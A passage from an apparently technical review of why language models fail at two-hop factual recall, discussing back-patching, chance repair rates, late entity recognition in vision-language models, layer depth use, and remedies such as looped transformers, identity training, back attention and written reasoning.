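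These numbers are large compared with the five or so layers that a named subject needed in Hochman and colleagues' tests of LLaMA 3.1 8B, so a shortage of layers can't be the usual problem. The count is an upper estimate, because an entity may become recoverable several layers before it is strong enough for the model to use. The model did run short of layers in the failures that Yu and colleagues traced, where the final position drew on the bridge entity only around layer 28.

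Failed queries also don't consistently have fewer layers left for the second lookup. In Pythia 6.9B, they had about two more layers left at the final position than correct queries did. The bridge entity appeared at the final position earlier in failed queries than in correct ones in three of the six models, and later in the other three. These averages cover only queries where Patchscopes found the entity, so they may hide a difference, but they don't support the idea that late arrival alone distinguishes failed queries from correct ones.

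### Running the lower layers again

Biran and colleagues used back-patching to test whether the lower layers hold facts that the upper layers lack. Back-patching reruns a failed query with a later layer's vector inserted at an earlier layer. Suppose the vector at "Imagine" represents Lennon after layer 12. If it replaces the vector after layer 3, layers 4 to 12 process Lennon instead of the song. The method needs no extra training and doesn't require knowing the bridge entity.

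Biran and colleagues tried the patches separately at the end of the description and at the final position. They counted a query as repaired if any pair of source and target layers produced the correct answer. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the share of the same failed queries in which Patchscopes had already found the answer at the final position.

| Model (layers) | Repaired by patching the description | Repaired by patching the final position | Answer already recoverable at the final position |
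|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 41.0% | 42.5% | 47% |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 32.4% | 36.1% | 33% |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 38.8% | 47.2% | 40% |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 57.3% | 57.8% | 50% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 66.3% | 56.4% | 65% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 63.2% | 61.8% | 52% |

In LLaMA 2 13B, patches at the description succeeded most often when the source was a lower layer, and never when the target was a high layer. At the final position, the best patches went from upper layers into low ones.

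Biran and colleagues suggest that the patch at the description gives the model a better chance of completing the first hop. If so, many of these repairs fix the first hop and are weak evidence about the second lookup. Biran and colleagues think the patch at the final position gives the model more layers to complete the second hop, and access to knowledge that may exist only in the lower layers.

Back-patching may instead strengthen an answer the model has already found, without any new lookup. The answer tends to appear in the upper layers at the final position, so a vector from there may already contain "Yoko Ono" before it is sent through the network again. The last two columns of the table are within ten points of each other in every model, as we would expect if back-patching repaired mostly the queries whose answers were already recoverable, but the totals don't show whether they are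 the same queries. Biran and colleagues' data could settle this if someone calculated the repair rate for only those queries where Patchscopes had found no answer.

*Layer-Order Inversion* similarly attributes failures to weak recall of later entities in the lower layers and weak extraction by attention in the upper layers. On questions the models got wrong, the answer's share of the Patchscopes output at the final position often stayed low, or only matched that of a bridge entity, even in deep layers. On this account, back-patching strengthens an early signal for the answer, and it can repair a failure even if the bridge entity did not arrive too late. The paper did not run its own patching experiments to test this.

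Back-patching also kept every correct answer correct, but under the same lenient criterion, which requires only that some layer pair preserve each answer. Copying a vector from layer 9 to layer 8 barely changes anything, so almost every correctly answered query will have such a pair. A single pair applied to all queries could still make many correct answers wrong.

### How often would a patch work by accident?

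A network with 32 layers has 496 pairs in which the source layer is above the target layer. With 40 layers there are 780, and with 80 there are 3,160. If each of *n* patches had an independent chance *p* of producing the right answer by accident, the chance that at least one would do so is

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* at only 0.1%, the accidental rate comes to 39% for 32 layers, 54% for 40 and 96% for 80. But patches between neighbouring layers give similar results, so they are far from independent. If the 496 patches in the 32-layer model behaved like 50 independent tries, the accidental rate would be about 5%. *p* also varies between queries, and must be higher when the answer belongs to a small set, such as currencies, or when the model had nearly chosen it without the patch.

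Accidents probably can't explain the whole effect. Pythia 6.9B has the fewest pairs of layers and the highest repair rate at the description, while LLaMA 3 70B has over six times as many pairs and a lower rate. But without a measured baseline, we can't tell how much of the 32% to 66% is not accidental. Biran and colleagues describe their experiments as generally giving lower bounds. That holds for Patchscopes, which can miss an entity that is present. But choosing the best of several hundred patches for each query raises the repair rate above what any single pair of layers could achieve.

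*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) uses a control that would suit back-patching. The study moves vectors from a run with written reasoning into a run that answers the same question directly. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, it then replaces each successful patch with a vector of the same length that points partly or wholly in a random direction. If *v* is the original vector and *u* is a random vector of length 1 at right angles to it, the replacement can be written as

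$$v_\alpha = \alpha\,v + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,\lVert v\rVert\,u$$

where α is the cosine similarity to the original. At α = 1 this is the real patch, and at α = 0 it is random.

For back-patching, the random vectors would have to go through the same search over all pairs of layers, because testing one random vector for each successful patch would give the control a single try where the real vectors had hundreds. Vectors from other queries with the same relations would be a stricter control. If a vector from "The spouse of the performer of Thriller is" also made the model answer "Yoko Ono", the repair would not depend on information about Lennon in the patched vector.

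Researchers could avoid the problem by choosing a pair of layers on half of the queries and testing it on the other half. *Auto-Patching* (2025) comes closer to this than Biran and colleagues do. It kept the source and target five layers apart and measured two-hop accuracy for each source layer. Accuracy was highest for source layers around 10 to 12, close to where Biran and colleagues first found the bridge entity at the final position in the Pythia models. Widening the gap between source and target also raised accuracy at first.

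### When the first hop is recognising an image

Vision-language models face a similar problem, and researchers have compared back-patching with a baseline in these models. A typical vision-language model connects an image encoder to an existing language model, its text backbone, through a small adapter that turns the image into vectors the backbone can process. To say which country a pictured glacier is in, the model has to recognise the Perito Moreno Glacier and then recall that it is in Argentina. Recognition is the first hop, and the second is recalling a fact that the backbone learned before it was connected to an image encoder.

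Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested 14 such models in *Too Late to Recall*. They built 15,000 questions from Wikipedia images and discarded those where the model could not name the entity in the picture, continuing until each model had answered 1,000 valid questions. They then asked the backbone the same questions with the entity named in text. Models trained on images and text together from the start have no separate backbone, so for these they compared the same model's answers to pictures and to names. The table gives accuracy for six of the models, with and without written reasoning.

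| Model | Entity named in text | Entity shown in image | Named, with written reasoning | Shown, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |

Eleven of the 14 models recalled less from images than from names. Four of the 11 lost two to four points, and with 1,000 questions, sampling error could account for some of that. The four LLaVA models lost 11 to 18 points, which is much too large to be sampling error.

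Venhoff and colleagues then examined which components each model relies on. They added noise to the tokens that identify the entity and estimated how much each attention or MLP layer contributed to the undisturbed answer:

$$a_{\ell,b}(t)=\Big|\sum_d G_{\ell,b}(t,d)\,\big(H^{\text{clean}}_{\ell,b}(t,d)-H^{\text{corr}}_{\ell,b}(t,d)\big)\Big|$$

Here *H* is the output of component *b* in layer ℓ at token *t*, computed with and without the noise. The index *d* runs over the numbers in that output vector, and *G* measures how sensitive the prediction is to the output. The result is averaged over 100 correctly answered questions per model.

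Every text backbone relied on both the early layers at the entity's name and the middle to late layers at the end of the prompt. When the entity appeared in an image, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B still relied on both, but the three LLaVA models in this test relied only on the middle to late layers at the end of the prompt.

The models had answered all of these questions correctly, so the LLaVA models can recall some facts without much help from the early layers at the entity. They correctly answered 56% to 64% as many questions from images as their backbones did from names. If the backbones also know the answers to those questions, a late second lookup in these models loses some of the backbone's facts but still reaches more than half of them.

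One test of when recognition happens used linear probes, trained at each layer to identify which of 50 kinds of object an image showed. In the LLaVA models, accuracy was poor in the early layers and rose sharply between the middle and late layers, while in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B it was high throughout. But the probes read the average of the question tokens rather than the image tokens. A late rise could therefore mean that the model recognised the object late, or that it recognised the object earlier and attention was slow to carry the information to the question tokens.

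Tests with written reasoning gave mixed support to the claim that late recognition causes the loss. If late recognition is the cause, writing the entity's name should let the early layers process it and bring the model up to its backbone's level. The two Pixtral models closed all or nearly all of the gap to their backbones, and LLaVA-1.5-13B closed half of its gap. LLaVA-MORE did not narrow its gap, and LLaVA-1.5-7B got slightly worse, which Venhoff and colleagues attribute to less structured responses.

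### Transplants against back-patching

The most direct test gave the vision-language models the early-layer outputs they were missing. For each of the three LLaVA models, Venhoff and colleagues took 100 questions that the backbone had answered correctly and the vision-language model had not. They recorded the outputs of the backbone's early MLP layers at the entity's name and inserted them into the vision-language model. Because an image has no token for the name, they used gradients to estimate which position would move the model furthest towards the backbone's answer, and inserted the outputs there.

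The transplant corrected 35% of the answers on average. Inserting the same outputs at random positions corrected 16%, and back-patching the image tokens corrected 13%.

The transplant is good evidence that the missing facts come from the early MLP layers, since supplying their output repaired a third of the failures without any change to the rest of the network. Its advantage over random placement is harder to interpret because the method, unlike random placement, chose the position that favoured the backbone's answer, which was the correct answer on these questions. The researchers also reported the best range of layers for each model.

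The comparison that matters most for Biran and colleagues' argument is between back-patching and random placement. Back-patching repaired 13% of about 300 questions and random placement repaired 16%, a difference of around nine answers that could easily be chance. Back-patching therefore did no better than a procedure that ignored where the information should go. But random placement can succeed for reasons other than chance, because the transplanted outputs carry true facts about the right entity and attention heads can read them from many positions. So 16% is probably higher than the accidental repair rate and should not be subtracted from the rates for text queries.

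The two versions of back-patching also differ too much for the 13% result to refute the earlier ones. Biran and colleagues moved one vector at a time and chose the best pair of layers for each query, whereas Venhoff and colleagues used one fixed setting per model. In the two smaller LLaVA models, they copied the outputs of layers 6 to 16 into layers 1 to 11, so some of the copied vectors came from layers where the probes could barely identify the object.

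If the copies overwrite the outputs of layers 1 to 11 at the image tokens, whatever those layers compute there is lost, and layer 12 is the first to process a patched vector. The patch lets the question's tokens read a more developed image earlier, but it does not let the early MLP layers look up facts about the glacier. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the patch ran from layers 27–37 to layers 13–23, so it did not involve the early layers. A fairer test would insert one recognised image vector at layer 1 or 2 and let every layer above it run.

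*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) also back-patched image tokens. To separate the benefit of an earlier, better representation from the benefit of extra computation, it applied the same patches to equivalent text prompts, which have no image to align. In most tasks and models, image prompts gained more than text prompts for a majority of layer choices. The exception was factual recall in Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B, where image prompts gained little and text prompts gained more in over half of the cases. Gemma-3-12B recognises images early, by Venhoff and colleagues' measurements, so it had little to gain from an earlier representation of the same entity. Biran and colleagues' experiment has no equivalent control, so extra computation may account for some of their repairs.

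Venhoff and colleagues also argue that the image vectors enter the backbone in the wrong form. In LLaVA models, the average absolute cosine similarity between an image vector and the backbone's word vectors was only 0.06 to 0.08. They conclude that the loss comes from this misalignment rather than from a lack of depth alone.

A low average is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a perfectly aligned image of a glacier should resemble the vector for "glacier" and not those for thousands of other words. Two random directions in a space with *D* dimensions have an average absolute similarity of about

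$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi D}}$$

or 0.012 for the 4,096 dimensions of the smaller LLaVA models. The image vectors are therefore several times closer to the word vectors than random directions would be. Comparing each image vector with the word for what it shows would be more informative.

Form and lateness are also hard to separate in these models. If image vectors enter in the wrong form and take half the network to become readable, recognition is late because the form was wrong. In a text query, "Imagine" enters in its ordinary form, and the early layers process it without difficulty. The problem arises only afterwards, when processing Lennon requires those same layers and they have already run.

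### What do the upper layers do?

A second lookup that runs late also depends on what the remaining layers usually do. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, using ten school maths problems. They ran each prompt normally, ran it again with one layer skipped, and measured how much the contribution of every later layer *l* changed:

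$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert}$$

where *h* is the vector entering a layer in the normal run and the bar marks the run with the skipped layer.

Skipping a layer changed what later layers did much more in the first half of the model than in the second, although second-half layers mattered just as much for predicting the next word. When the researchers skipped layers only at earlier tokens, skipping those in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the prediction for the current token and does not compute results that other tokens use.

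If this holds for two-hop queries, it considerably reduces the number of useful layers at the description. A bridge entity that appears at "Imagine" around layer 9 of 32 has 23 layers above it, but only about seven of them come before the midpoint. Anything that later layers add to the vector at "Imagine" would make little difference to the answer at "is". Seven layers may still be enough to add some of Lennon's attributes, since the model does this quickly for a named subject.

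At the final position, the bridge entity typically appears around the middle layers, so a second lookup there would have to run in later layers, which barely build on one another. A single step could still read Lennon and the relation and add Ono's name, because its input is in place by the midpoint and its output directly affects the next word. But a direct question uses one set of layers for enrichment and a later set, which depends on the first, for extraction. A second hop in the upper half may have to do both in one stage, which could explain why so many answers come out weak.

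Csordás and colleagues also looked for deeper computation in questions with more hops. They defined a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance *e*:

$$d=\frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_m e_m}$$

On MQuAKE, with 20 questions for each number of hops, the score did not rise with the number of hops. But the score measures a layer's effect on future tokens. A second lookup at the final position supplies the next word, so it would barely affect the score unless the answer ran to several tokens. The result is therefore better evidence against the upper layers passing intermediate results between tokens than against a late lookup.

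The upper layers can do more than refine an answer. When Feng and colleagues taught OLMo who the mayor of Tokyo was, the second hop depended on what the last eight of the model's 32 layers had learned. Those layers may refine answers on most text and recall facts at the final position only on the few prompts that require it.

Making the network deeper does not seem to give the second hop much more room. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the internal vectors of Qwen2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B model, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. The larger model appears to spread the same computation over more layers. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) found in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* that the share of layers doing substantial work stayed stable across Qwen2.5 models from 1.5B to 32B. That share didn't rise on harder problems or in versions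 trained to write long reasoning.

The LLaMA 3 models follow the same pattern. In correctly answered queries, the bridge entity appeared at the description 28% of the way up the 8B model and 34% of the way up the 70B model. The larger model has 53 layers left, compared with 23 in the smaller one, but its first hop also took three times as many layers.

Other results suggest that this comes from training rather than the architecture. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) tested models on relational reasoning tasks of varying difficulty. The models trained under a less constrained regime used more layers to combine information and reached plausible predictions earlier on easier tasks. Csordás and colleagues found that small transformers trained from scratch on maths problems used deeper layers for later steps of the calculation, but fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on such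 problems mostly did not produce this pattern.

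## Can reuse be built in by looping layers or aligning representations?

If the second hop fails because it can't reach the weights used to answer direct questions, giving it access to those weights should fix it. Researchers have tried this mostly by changing the architecture or training data of small transformers, and in one case by adding a component to pretrained models. Success would suggest that missing access was at least part of the problem, unless the change instead taught the model a direct association or a second copy of each fact.

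### Running the same layers twice

To repair isolated second hops, Wang and colleagues called for memory that several layers can use, or for running the same layers more than once (recurrence). *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) reports that Wang and colleagues also showed that a model with shared parameters could compose isolated facts.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* applies the idea to the eight-layer model that failed on isolated second hops. The researchers made the top four layers use the same weights as the bottom four, so the network stores four layers and runs them twice. In general, a looped transformer computes

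$$H^{(k+1)} = f(H^{(k)}), \qquad k = 0, \dots, K-1$$

where *H*⁽⁰⁾ holds the input vectors of the tokens, *f* is the shared block of layers and *K* is the number of passes, here two.

For the query "Imagine, performer, spouse", the first pass through the looped block forms a representation of Lennon at "performer". The second pass takes the first pass's output as its input. At "spouse", attention reads the Lennon representation from the previous position, and the block retrieves his wife using the same weights that answer "Lennon, spouse". Both passes can therefore use a fact learned from direct questions.

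The table gives accuracy on new queries. Without sharing, the model scored near zero whenever the second hop was an isolated fact.

| Model and data | Practised first, isolated second | Both isolated | Isolated first, practised second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbolic | 97% | 84% | 97% |
| Llama-style, symbolic | 83% | 54% | 99% |
| GPT-style, Wikidata text | 79% | 66% | 98% |
| Llama-style, Wikidata text | 74% | 62% | 98% |

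The top row may be a best case. In an appendix, the shared model reached about 60% when both facts were isolated and 80% when only the first was. Accuracy also rose with the number of layers. A four-layer version, with two layers run twice, trained unstably and reached only about 10% when both facts were isolated.

The Wikidata rows use about 16,000 real facts written in natural language. For each pair of relations, the researchers capped each answer at a fifth of the queries, which limits how well a model can do by guessing from the relations alone. But the facts came from the unusually dense part of Wikidata described earlier, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary text.

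Looping did not make training steps slower. The standard model took 263 hours for 3.5 million steps on four accelerator chips, and the looped one took 87 hours for 1.2 million. Both took about a quarter of a second per step, as expected, since each runs eight layers.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues separated the effect of shared weights from that of extra computation in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026). They trained a four-layer block on a graph of the same size and ran it one, two, four or eight times. With one pass, the model never answered queries made from two isolated facts. With two passes, it learned to answer some of them. With four passes, it converged in about 2,000 epochs (complete runs through the training data), compared with 7,000 for two.

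The most useful control was an ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as the four-layer block run twice and has twice as many layers in which to store facts. It recovered the bridge entity for isolated facts but never completed the second hop, so extra depth did not help without shared weights.

Looped models also handled longer chains. On a smaller graph, Kohli and colleagues trained a model with eight passes on chains of up to 12 hops, and it could answer chains of up to 19 when they ran the block more times at test. Another model took over 1.3 million steps to learn chains of up to four hops, then reached 19 hops after very few more steps. We would expect this if the model had learned one lookup and could repeat it. But running the block too many times lowered the score of the correct answer relative to its nearest competitor, a problem known as overthinking.

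### A bridge entity in the wrong form

In these experiments, the isolated facts connected entities that also appeared in practised facts, so the models had seen most bridge entities in two-hop queries. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed that advantage by using two separate sets of 500 entities that shared only their 50 relations. The model learned all 5,000 facts about each set as direct questions, but saw two-hop queries only about the first set.

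After 3,000 epochs, a looped model with two passes answered every direct question correctly after the first pass. It also answered 71.1% of new two-hop queries about the first set but only 8.3% about the second. (The first figure may be low because the training data had only two composed queries per practised fact.)

A lack of access to the facts can't explain the 8.3%, because the second pass used weights that recalled every fact perfectly. The bridge entity was also present after the first pass, when the logit lens gave it a probability of essentially 1 in both sets. But the vector at that point had a cosine similarity of only 0.33 to the entity's input vector in the first set and 0.27 in the second. The lens can still detect the entity because the entity only has to score higher than the others. At a similarity of 0.3, the part of the vector that points in other directions is about 95%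 as long as the whole vector, and it may disrupt the next lookup.

Fu and colleagues then repaired the vector without any training. Between the two passes, they found the token that the lens ranked highest and mixed its input vector into the one at the first relation:

$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\mathrm{Norm}(E_{b_{\max}})$$

Here *b*ₘₐₓ is the top-ranked token, *E* gives its input vector, and α controls the strength of the mixture. At α = 0.1, accuracy on the second set rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. At α of about 0.5, accuracy approached 100% on both sets.

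This is good evidence for Balesni and colleagues' conjecture about output and input forms, but it doesn't prove that the same mismatch caused their models to fail on invented triplets. Those models had separate weights in every layer, so the second hop may have lacked access to the stored fact as well as an input in the right form.

DiscoLoop builds the repair into the architecture. After each pass, it adds a soft version of the decoded token's input vector to the internal vector at every position, using learned weights. It reached near-perfect accuracy on symbolic and synthetic-language tasks in fewer training steps. In ordinary pretraining, it reached a lower loss and better benchmark scores than other looped models. Those pretraining results don't show that it composes real facts better.

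Sharing weights can itself encourage alignment. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, weight sharing raised the similarity between the bridge entity's vector after four layers and its input vector from 0.35 to 0.68. One layer later, the similarity to the corresponding vector in the direct question was 0.81, compared with about zero in the standard model. This later comparison is less informative, because layers 1 and 5 apply the same weights in the looped model, while nothing in a standard model encourages their outputs to match.

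### Teaching the upper layers separately

A network can also keep separate weights if its upper layers learn the missing facts directly. As described earlier, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* did this by feeding isolated facts to the upper layers as hidden vectors. The researchers objected that this adds a training stage and takes more compute, but it took only 0.88 hours on top of the original 263. A more serious limit is that the model must already represent each entity consistently, and someone has to know which facts it has not practised. Because the upper layers learn each fact again, the model gains a second copy instead of reusing the first.

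The researchers also tried to imitate shared weights by training both halves of the network on facts given as ordinary input vectors. When they trained the halves separately and removed direct questions from the rest of the data, accuracy stayed high if only the second hop was isolated, but was 25% if only the first hop was isolated and 15% if both were. The latter two scores were about four times those from training only the upper half this way, but far below the looped model's.

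Venuto and Venuto kept the standard eight-layer architecture and changed only the training data, showing every fact a second time with a meaningless placeholder in front. "Lennon, spouse" was repeated as "placeholder, Lennon, spouse", which puts Lennon where "performer" appears in the two-hop query and "spouse" where the second relation appears. On a small, dense graph of 200 entities and 20 relations, with 12.6 two-hop queries per practised fact, accuracy on queries made from two isolated facts rose from near zero to 100%.

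Their ablations make it doubtful that this is reuse. When only some of the isolated facts appeared in the new format, the model generalized only partially. If the format had trained the upper layers to use whatever the lower layers store, a sample of facts should have been enough for full generalization. The partial result is consistent with the model having to relearn each fact in a form the second hop can use.

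The method also failed if only the isolated facts appeared in the new format, or if the training data contained no two-hop queries. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the practised facts link the new format to the composition the model has already learned. This is a hypothesis, since the lower layers could instead answer the new prompts the way they answer other direct questions. On a graph of 2,000 entities, the model generalized more slowly and had not reached full accuracy when training ended.

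### Teaching the model that Lennon is Lennon

In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) proposed a simpler addition to the data. For every bridge entity, they added an example in which the model has to output the same entity it receives. This Identity Bridge needs no architectural change and no two-hop examples.

Single-fact training does not force a model to represent an entity the same way as an output and as an input. Training it on an identity task, such as mapping "Lennon" to "Lennon", ties the two forms together. Lin and colleagues tested a model without this training by replacing the bridge entity in a direct question with the vector produced by a first hop. The model could not find the answer for held-out combinations.

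They explained the effect with a much simpler model, which adds up a score vector for each token in the prompt:

$$f(X) = \Big(\sum_{t} E_{x_t}\Big) W_{\mathrm{proj}}$$

where *E* gives the vector of each input token *x*ₜ and *W*ₚᵣₒⱼ turns the sum into scores for the possible outputs. The invented scores below show how such a model can answer a two-hop query.

| Tokens in the prompt | Score for Lennon | Score for Ono | Score for another spouse |
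|---|---|---|---|
| Lennon | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Imagine | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| performer | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| spouse | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Imagine, performer | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Imagine, performer, spouse | 8 | 9 | 4 |

The identity task makes "Lennon" score Lennon highly, and the marriage fact makes it score Ono highly. "Imagine" also has to score Lennon highly. Training favours solutions in which tokens share structure, so "Imagine" acquires the same pattern as "Lennon", including the high score for Ono. Without the identity task, "Lennon" would not have to score Lennon highly, the two patterns would have nothing in common, and "Imagine" would not score Ono above any other spouse. Lin and colleagues proved both outcomes for the simplest version of the task.

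This model has no sequence of layers to find Lennon and then look up his wife, so it answers by direct association. GPT-2-style transformers seem to do something similar. As the number of first-hop relations rose from one to nine, their accuracy fell along with the simple model's. Three newer 12-layer designs were nearly perfect with one relation, but their accuracy also declined steadily as relations were added. When only a proportion of the identity examples was kept, accuracy closely followed that proportion, which suggests that each bridge entity needs its own example.

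Stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights recovered much of the loss. They also seemed to bring the first-hop vectors closer to the bridge entity's own, which would be a better sign of genuine composition. However, the evidence comes from t-SNE, which compresses vectors into two dimensions and can distort the distances between them.

The remedy failed a harder test. Venuto and Venuto adapted it to their graph, where any of 20 relations could appear at either hop, and trained a model without two-hop queries. The model's accuracy on new two-hop queries stayed at zero.

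Lin and colleagues argue that pretrained models already have an identity bridge, because ordinary text often requires them to repeat names. They fine-tuned some of these models on single facts and then left the first relation out of the two-hop prompt, asking, for example, in which city a novel "was born". The probability of the correct city rose, especially for queries that fine-tuning had made answerable. They interpret this as evidence of a direct link from the novel to the city. But "was born" normally describes a person, so the wording may lead the model to the novel's author and then to the author's birthplace.

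### Letting early layers read later ones

Yu and colleagues designed back attention for failures in which the bridge entity arrives too late. Unlike ordinary attention, it lets an early layer read vectors from later layers:

$$B = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{h_s W^q (h_t W^k)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d'}}\right) h_t W^v W^o$$

Here *h*ₛ holds the vectors at the early layer, *h*ₜ holds the vectors from that layer to the top of the network, *d*′ is the width of the attention component, and the *W* matrices are learned. After a normal run, the model adds *B* to the input of the early layer and runs again from there. Unlike back-patching, the method learns which vectors to move.

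They inserted the new component at layer 6 and fine-tuned it with the pretrained weights frozen. The table gives accuracy on Biran and colleagues' two-hop data.

| Model | Original | With back attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.5% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.5% | 37.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.8% | 40.1% |

The new parameters reportedly make up 0.002% of Llama 3 8B, or about 160,000 weights. The increase in inference compute is proportionally much larger, because a 32-layer model has to run about 26 of its layers twice.

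In the example "Mozart's mother's spouse is", back attention moved information from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" into layer 6 at the final position, which lets the lower layers process Mozart's mother. On sums of three numbers, back attention at layer 6 improved Llama 7B's accuracy from 67.1% to 93.2%, and the gain shrank steadily at higher layers. We would expect this pattern if the benefit comes from running the lower layers again, though the test involved arithmetic rather than stored facts.

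But Yu and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with the original ones, so some of the gain may come from training on the task. Llama 3 8B also improved from 65.1% to 86.2% on StrategyQA, a set of general reasoning questions, and from 21.1% to 88.9% on a set of arithmetic problems. A better control would train a component of the same size that can't read later layers. Testing bridge entities that never appeared during fine-tuning would show whether the models had learned a general way to reach stored facts. Even with back attention, all four models got more than half of the two-hop queries wrong.

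### Why writing the name works

Writing out the bridge entity requires no change to the network. Once the model has written "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon, and his spouse is", the second hop is a direct question preceded by some text. Ordinary recall can then run from the first layer, so the model needs to store the marriage only once.

This solves both the access problem and the form problem, because choosing a token also discards everything else in the internal vector. Fu and colleagues did much the same inside the network when they set α to 1, which replaced the vector entirely with the input vector of its most likely token. But their symbolic entities were single tokens, and "John Lennon" takes at least two, so a single replacement could not supply the whole name.

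Written reasoning also works better than looping in the symbolic tests. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* acknowledges that earlier researchers trained models on the same kind of data to write out the bridge entity, and that these models reached nearly 100% accuracy on queries made from two isolated facts. Biran and colleagues thought written reasoning would be far more effective than latent methods if accuracy were the only goal.

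Writing out the intermediate step takes at least one extra forward pass per token, and the training data must include the bridge entity if the model has to learn the format. Wang and colleagues also point out that written steps are not available during large-scale pretraining, when a model acquires most of its abilities. Pan and colleagues describe the written text as external memory and discuss research on "iteration heads", attention heads that read a model's earlier steps to carry an intermediate result forward. If the model writes the wrong intermediate answer, such as "Paul McCartney" as the performer of "Imagine", the second lookup can work perfectly and still name the wrong person.
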